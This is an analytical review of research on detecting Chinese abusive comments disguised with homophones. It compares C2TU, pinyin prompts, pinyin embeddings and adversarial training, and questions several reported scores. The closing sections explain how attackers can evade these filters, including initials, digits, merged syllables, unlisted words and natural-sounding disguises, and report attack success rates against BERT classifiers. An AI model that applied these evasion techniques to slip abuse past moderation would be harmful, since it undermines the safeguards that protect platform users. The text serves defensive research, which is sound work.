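The word list for ToxiCloakCN has 387 entries, including about two dozen single characters. One of them is 鸡 (jī, "chicken"), which is also an insult. Matching on sound alone would change 手机 (shǒujī, "mobile phone") to 手鸡 ("hand chicken"), and would also replace dozens of other characters pronounced ji with 鸡. In the ToxiCloakCN test, it wrongly changed 18.74% of all characters.

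Ma and colleagues also tested C2TU on comments from COLD, using a list of 115 words, none of them a single character. Matching alone wrongly changed only 0.94% of the characters in this test. Most words on the list are search terms used to collect COLD's comments, such as 北京 (Běijīng) and 爸爸 (bàba, "dad"), rather than insults.

### How C2TU works

The method needs no training and has five steps:

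1. Link characters that sound the same or similar, ignoring tone.
2. Reduce the word list to original spellings. For example, 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") is a popular disguise for 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), so only 垃圾 stays on the list.
3. Compare every string in the text with every listed word of the same length. The string is a candidate if each of its characters is linked to the character in the same position in the listed word.
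4. Use a language model to estimate whether the posted string or the listed word is more likely in that sentence.
5. Restore the listed word that has the largest advantage over the posted string, then recalculate the rest. Stop when no listed word is more likely than the string it would replace.

Recalculating helps because each restored word makes the context clearer for the next one. When Ma and colleagues made all the replacements at once, accuracy fell.

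One version of C2TU uses BERT for step 4. It hides the characters of a word one at a time and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that BERT gives them:

(1/N) × [log P(x₁ | rest) + … + log P(x_N | rest)],

where N is the number of characters in the word and "rest" is the text with that one character hidden. The average keeps longer words from scoring lower merely because they have more characters.

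The other version uses a large language model, which predicts each token from the preceding ones. Its probability for a word therefore ignores everything after the word. C2TU avoids this by comparing whole sentences. Let X be the posted text, w the posted string, l the listed word, and X′ the text with l in place of w. The probability of w given the words around it is P(X) divided by the probability of those surrounding words. The probability of l is P(X′) divided by the same number, which cancels out:

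log P(w | context) − log P(l | context) = log P(X) − log P(X′).

If the result is negative, the listed word fits better and C2TU may restore it.

Suppose 博彩 ("gambling") is on the list and an advertisement reads 菠菜网站开户 ("open an account at the spinach website"). If the model gives the posted text a log probability of −38 and the version with 博彩 −31 (all figures here are invented), the difference of −7 means the 博彩 version is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely, so the program restores 博彩. For 菠菜炒鸡蛋 ("spinach stir-fried with eggs"), the figures might be −24 for the posted text and −39 for the version with 博彩, so the program keeps 菠菜.

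### What the filter gains and loses

The table shows what happened to every 10,000 characters of ToxiCloakCN text, about 260 of which were disguised. The last column is a whole-sentence F1 score from 0 to 100. A method succeeds on a disguised sentence only if it changes every disguised character and no others.

| Method | Disguised characters changed | Restored correctly | Other characters wrongly changed | Sentence-level detection F1 |
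|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 241 | 202 | 1,874 | 3.96 |
| With BERT filter | 155 | 142 | 29 | 62.65 |
| With large language model filter | 179 | 167 | 18 | 74.67 |

Matching on sound alone finds more of the disguised characters than either filtered version, but its false matches put errors in nearly every sentence. If it wrongly changes 19% of ordinary characters and the errors occur independently, a sentence of 20 ordinary characters has only a 1.5% chance (0.81²⁰) of having no errors.

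Matching alone was also much less accurate than leaving every sentence unchanged would have been. It handled 7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 84% for the version with a large language model. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that at least 59% of the sentences contained nothing to restore, so a program that changed nothing would have been right at least that often.

The filter cuts wrong changes by 99%, but it rejects some correct matches, so the share of disguised characters that C2TU finds falls from 93% to 69%.

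The best general spelling corrector in the test scored an F1 of 47.81. DeepSeek-V3 scored 28.66 when prompted to correct the disguised words, although it is almost 100 times the size of the model in C2TU's filter. The scoring may have put DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage, because any change in a sentence's length counted as a failure and C2TU never changes it.

These F1 scores measure how well each method restores characters, but Ma and colleagues do not report whether a toxicity detector labels the restored comments more accurately.

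The tests also gave C2TU an important advantage because its word lists contained nearly every word that could be hidden. A platform's list would be less complete. According to Ma and colleagues, the program that disguised ToxiCloakCN took its target words from an existing list of offensive terms, and C2TU used a cleaned version of that list. For COLD, they created the disguised comments themselves, targeting the same 115 words that C2TU would look for.

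The texts may also have been only lightly disguised. Ma and colleagues counted 2.6% of the characters in ToxiCloakCN as disguised, while Xiao and colleagues say they replaced 30%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the figure is 2.6%, a language model has far more intact context to work with than it would at 30%.

Wrong changes to harmless text are rare per character, but they add up across comments. At 18 wrong changes per 10,000 characters, assuming the errors are evenly spread, a platform would put a listed word into about one in 14 comments of 40 characters. At the COLD rate of 2 per 10,000, this would happen in one in 125 comments. Neither rate necessarily applies to everyday posts, which contain fewer swearwords than ToxiCloakCN.

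### Does adding pinyin to the prompt help?

A simpler method is to give a language model the pinyin along with the comment. This requires no word list, and the model can use the pinyin or ignore it, depending on the comment.

Xiao and colleagues tried matching on sound on ToxiCloakCN and reported that it reduced performance on the disguised comments for all models, but their table contradicts this for GPT-4o. The scores below are macro F1 with Chinese instructions.

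| Model | Original, text only | Original, with pinyin | Disguised, text only | Disguised, with pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.669 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.741 |

Pinyin lowered the scores of the three small, fine-tuned models on disguised comments by about 0.02 to 0.03 but raised GPT-4o's score by 0.014. With English instructions, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.709 to 0.719, while the small models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

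GPT-4o's gain is too small to prove that pinyin helped. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models pinyin without the characters. A homophone has the same pinyin as the original, so the plain and disguised comments should have been nearly identical, and each small model did score the same on both. GPT-4o scored 0.741 on the plain comments and 0.723 on the disguised ones. With English instructions, it scored 0.678 on the plain comments and 0.649 on the disguised ones. Its answers apparently varied enough between runs to change the score by 0.02 or 0.03, which is more than the gain from adding pinyin.

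All these scores come from the June 2024 preprint, and the published version replaced the GPT-4o figures. The preprint is therefore weak evidence for either side of the dispute.

In the pinyin-only test, the disguise no longer affected the small models, but with Chinese instructions they scored 0.61 to 0.63, compared with about 0.67 when they read the disguised characters. Converting everything to pinyin removes the wrong characters, but also the correct ones that distinguish words with the same sound.

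Guo and colleagues later tried the idea on their RedNote comments. They added tone-free pinyin to the prompt and told two models to consider it together with the text.

| Model | Offensive comments missed, of 250 | False alarms, of 250 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 → 125 | 6 → 9 | 0.597 → 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 → 105 | 37 → 39 | 0.627 → 0.668 |

With pinyin, both models caught about 15 more offensive comments but also raised two or three more false alarms. This is stronger evidence that pinyin helps than GPT-4o's small gain on ToxiCloakCN, because the improvement is larger and appears in two models from different developers. Pinyin also did better than step-by-step reasoning, which made both models miss more offensive comments.

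The two studies do not necessarily conflict. On ToxiCloakCN, pinyin most hurt small models that had been fine-tuned on COLD, while Guo and colleagues used larger models without fine-tuning. The comments they used also differed from ToxiCloakCN's in that people had disguised them.

Guo and colleagues had no undisguised versions of the comments, so they can't know how much the disguise reduced accuracy, or whether pinyin "recovers much of the lost accuracy", as they say. Even with pinyin, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive comments.

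The extra false alarms matter more when abuse is rare. If 500 of 10,000 disguised comments were offensive, then at the rates in this test, GPT-4o with pinyin would catch 32 more of them but wrongly flag 114 more harmless ones. The figure of 114 is based on only three comments, so it could easily be much smaller or larger.

All the harmless RedNote comments contained substitutions, so the test doesn't show how adding pinyin affects ordinary posts. On the undisguised ToxiCloakCN comments, adding pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.033 with Chinese instructions and 0.003 with English ones. A platform could limit any such drop by adding pinyin only to comments that look disguised, though it would need a way to recognise them.

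### Building pinyin into the classifier

A classifier can also receive pinyin as part of its input vectors. In the first study of Argot, Zhang and colleagues combined each word's usual vector with one for its pinyin, which lowered the attack's average success rate only from 70.1% to 65.4%. In the 2022 extension, Liu and colleagues specify that these figures are for a character-based CNN and an attack that used only similar-sounding words.

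The classifier may have made little use of the pinyin. In ordinary reviews, the character already identifies the word, so the model gains little in training from using sound as well. Argot's replacements also include near-homophones, whose pinyin can differ from the original's. The full Argot attack fooled even ChineseBERT, a version of BERT that also encodes each character's sound and shape, 77.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% for ordinary BERT.

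Sound vectors had looked much more useful in TextShield, the defence by Li and colleagues, on texts that users had disguised. Unlike Argot, those users could not test replacements on the classifier until one worked.

### Training on disguised text

A classifier trained on 部好 labelled as a complaint can learn that 部 sometimes means "not". Adversarial training uses this idea by adding successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels.

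Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training on the BERT review classifier they had attacked in 2023. They ran attacks on 1,000 training reviews, trained the model further on the altered reviews that had fooled it, and then attacked the model again.

| Attack | Similarity filter | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones and near-homophones | no | 74.1% | 40.8% |
| Homophones and near-homophones | yes | 49.6% | 35.9% |
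| All four kinds of replacement | no | 96.0% | 77.8% |
| All four kinds of replacement | yes | 87.5% | 60.3% |

Without the similarity filter, homophones lost more of their effect than any other kind of replacement. This may be because the same few substitutions, such as 部 for 不, work in many reviews, so the model can learn them from a small number of examples. The combined attack still succeeded most of the time.

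Liu and colleagues don't report the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary reviews. A drop in accuracy wouldn't show up in the attack success rate, which leaves out texts that the model already gets wrong. They also don't report how many words the attack had to change after the retraining. If it had to change more, the altered reviews would be harder to read, and the defence would be better than the success rates suggest.

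In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a much larger training set, HED-COLD, which contains 10,000 altered sentences from COLD. They took replacements from the top suggestions of Google's input software, so many resemble real typing errors, such as 东百 (dōngbǎi) for 东北 (Dōngběi, "the northeast"). Some suggestions came from typing by shape instead of sound. A program also reordered parts of sentences, and a similarity filter removed sentences whose meaning seemed to have changed. People compared a tenth of the remaining sentences with their originals and judged that 96% preserved both meaning and tone.

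The researchers trained each model on 25,726 ordinary COLD comments, then trained another copy on those plus 7,000 altered sentences.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary text | Accuracy, altered text | F1, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.5% → 82.2% | 80.7% → 82.8% | 0.771 → 0.804 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% → 83.8% | 81.4% → 83.7% | 0.776 → 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% → 82.1% | 52.4% → 84.9% | 0.618 → 0.865 |
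| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% → 82.7% | 72.3% → 85.8% | 0.653 → 0.876 |

BERT improved by about two percentage points on altered text and did no worse on ordinary text. The Qwen models improved much more, but most of their gain also appeared on ordinary text, so it can't come mainly from learning to recognise disguised words. When Wu and colleagues left the homophone replacements out of Qwen2.5-7B's training, its F1 fell by 0.073 on altered text and 0.078 on ordinary text. The original Qwen models may have been poorly trained for the task.

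### Scores that do not fit the test set

Some of the HED-COLD scores are impossible for the test set that Wu and colleagues describe. The set has 3,000 sentences, 1,526 offensive and 1,474 inoffensive. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B without the extra training, has a recall of 0.966 and a precision of 0.453. With that recall, it caught 1,474 offensive sentences. Even if it had also flagged every inoffensive sentence, half of its flags would have been correct, so its precision could not be below 0.50.

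The other scores suggest where the problem lies. If a is accuracy, p precision, r recall and q the share of offensive texts, then

1 − a = q × [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

The first term in the brackets counts missed offensive texts and the second counts false alarms. Solving for q gives about 40% for all four models before the extra training, instead of the stated 51%. For the two retrained Qwen models it gives about 60%.

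One explanation is that 40% of the test texts were offensive and the researchers calculated the retrained Qwen models' precision and recall for the inoffensive 60%. The F1 scores before and after retraining would then refer to different classes of text, and accuracy would be the safer comparison. BERT's scores imply that the class they refer to made up 40% of the test texts before the training and 44% after it, so both of its F1 scores probably refer to offensive texts.

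Wu and colleagues also tested the training on ToxiCloakCN, which their models had not seen. On disguised comments, macro F1 rose from 0.566 to 0.658 for COLDetector, a BERT model, and from 0.547 to 0.718 for Mistral. The size of these gains is doubtful too, because the models' starting scores are identical to those in the ToxiCloakCN preprint on plain comments but lower on disguised ones. The preprint gives Mistral 0.669 on disguised comments, which would reduce its gain from 0.171 to 0.049.

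After the training, every model scored slightly higher on the disguised comments than on the originals, by 0.007 to 0.024, even though a disguise should not make abuse easier to recognise. The models may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse, which would help if offensive comments were disguised more often than inoffensive ones. On a real platform, such a model would wrongly flag people who had made a pun or a typing error. Wu and colleagues did not test for this.

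### An attacker who knows about the defence

In the tests of Argot's pinyin vectors and Liu and colleagues' retrained model, the attack could query the defended classifier, and it still often succeeded against both defences. The tests of C2TU, pinyin prompts and HED-COLD used fixed sets of disguised texts, so they show only how these defences handle writers who do not adapt to them.

Someone who knew about C2TU could evade it with initials, digits or merged syllables such as 报吃 ("newspaper eat") for 不好吃 ("not tasty"), because it checks only strings of Chinese characters that are the same length as a listed word. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't handle emoji, split characters or homophones from other languages.

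An attacker can also disguise words that aren't on the list, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 about an earlier defence based on suspicious terms. Argot chooses words by their effect on the classifier, whether or not they look suspicious. In a shopping review, the most important word may be 不 ("not"), and a list that included it would match every character pronounced bu.

Pinyin prompts don't rely on a list that an attacker could avoid, but they help less with near-homophones that differ in a consonant, such as Helan ("the Netherlands") for Henan. Because the pinyin spellings differ, the model would need to have learned that some speakers confuse n and l.

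A disguise that makes sense in its sentence is harder for C2TU to undo. The RedNote insult that reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" is a normal sentence, so a language model may well assign it a higher probability than the insult. C2TU would then leave it unchanged, even if every hidden word were on its list. A platform could have C2TU restore listed words that are slightly less likely than the posted text, but C2TU would then also put more insults into harmless comments.
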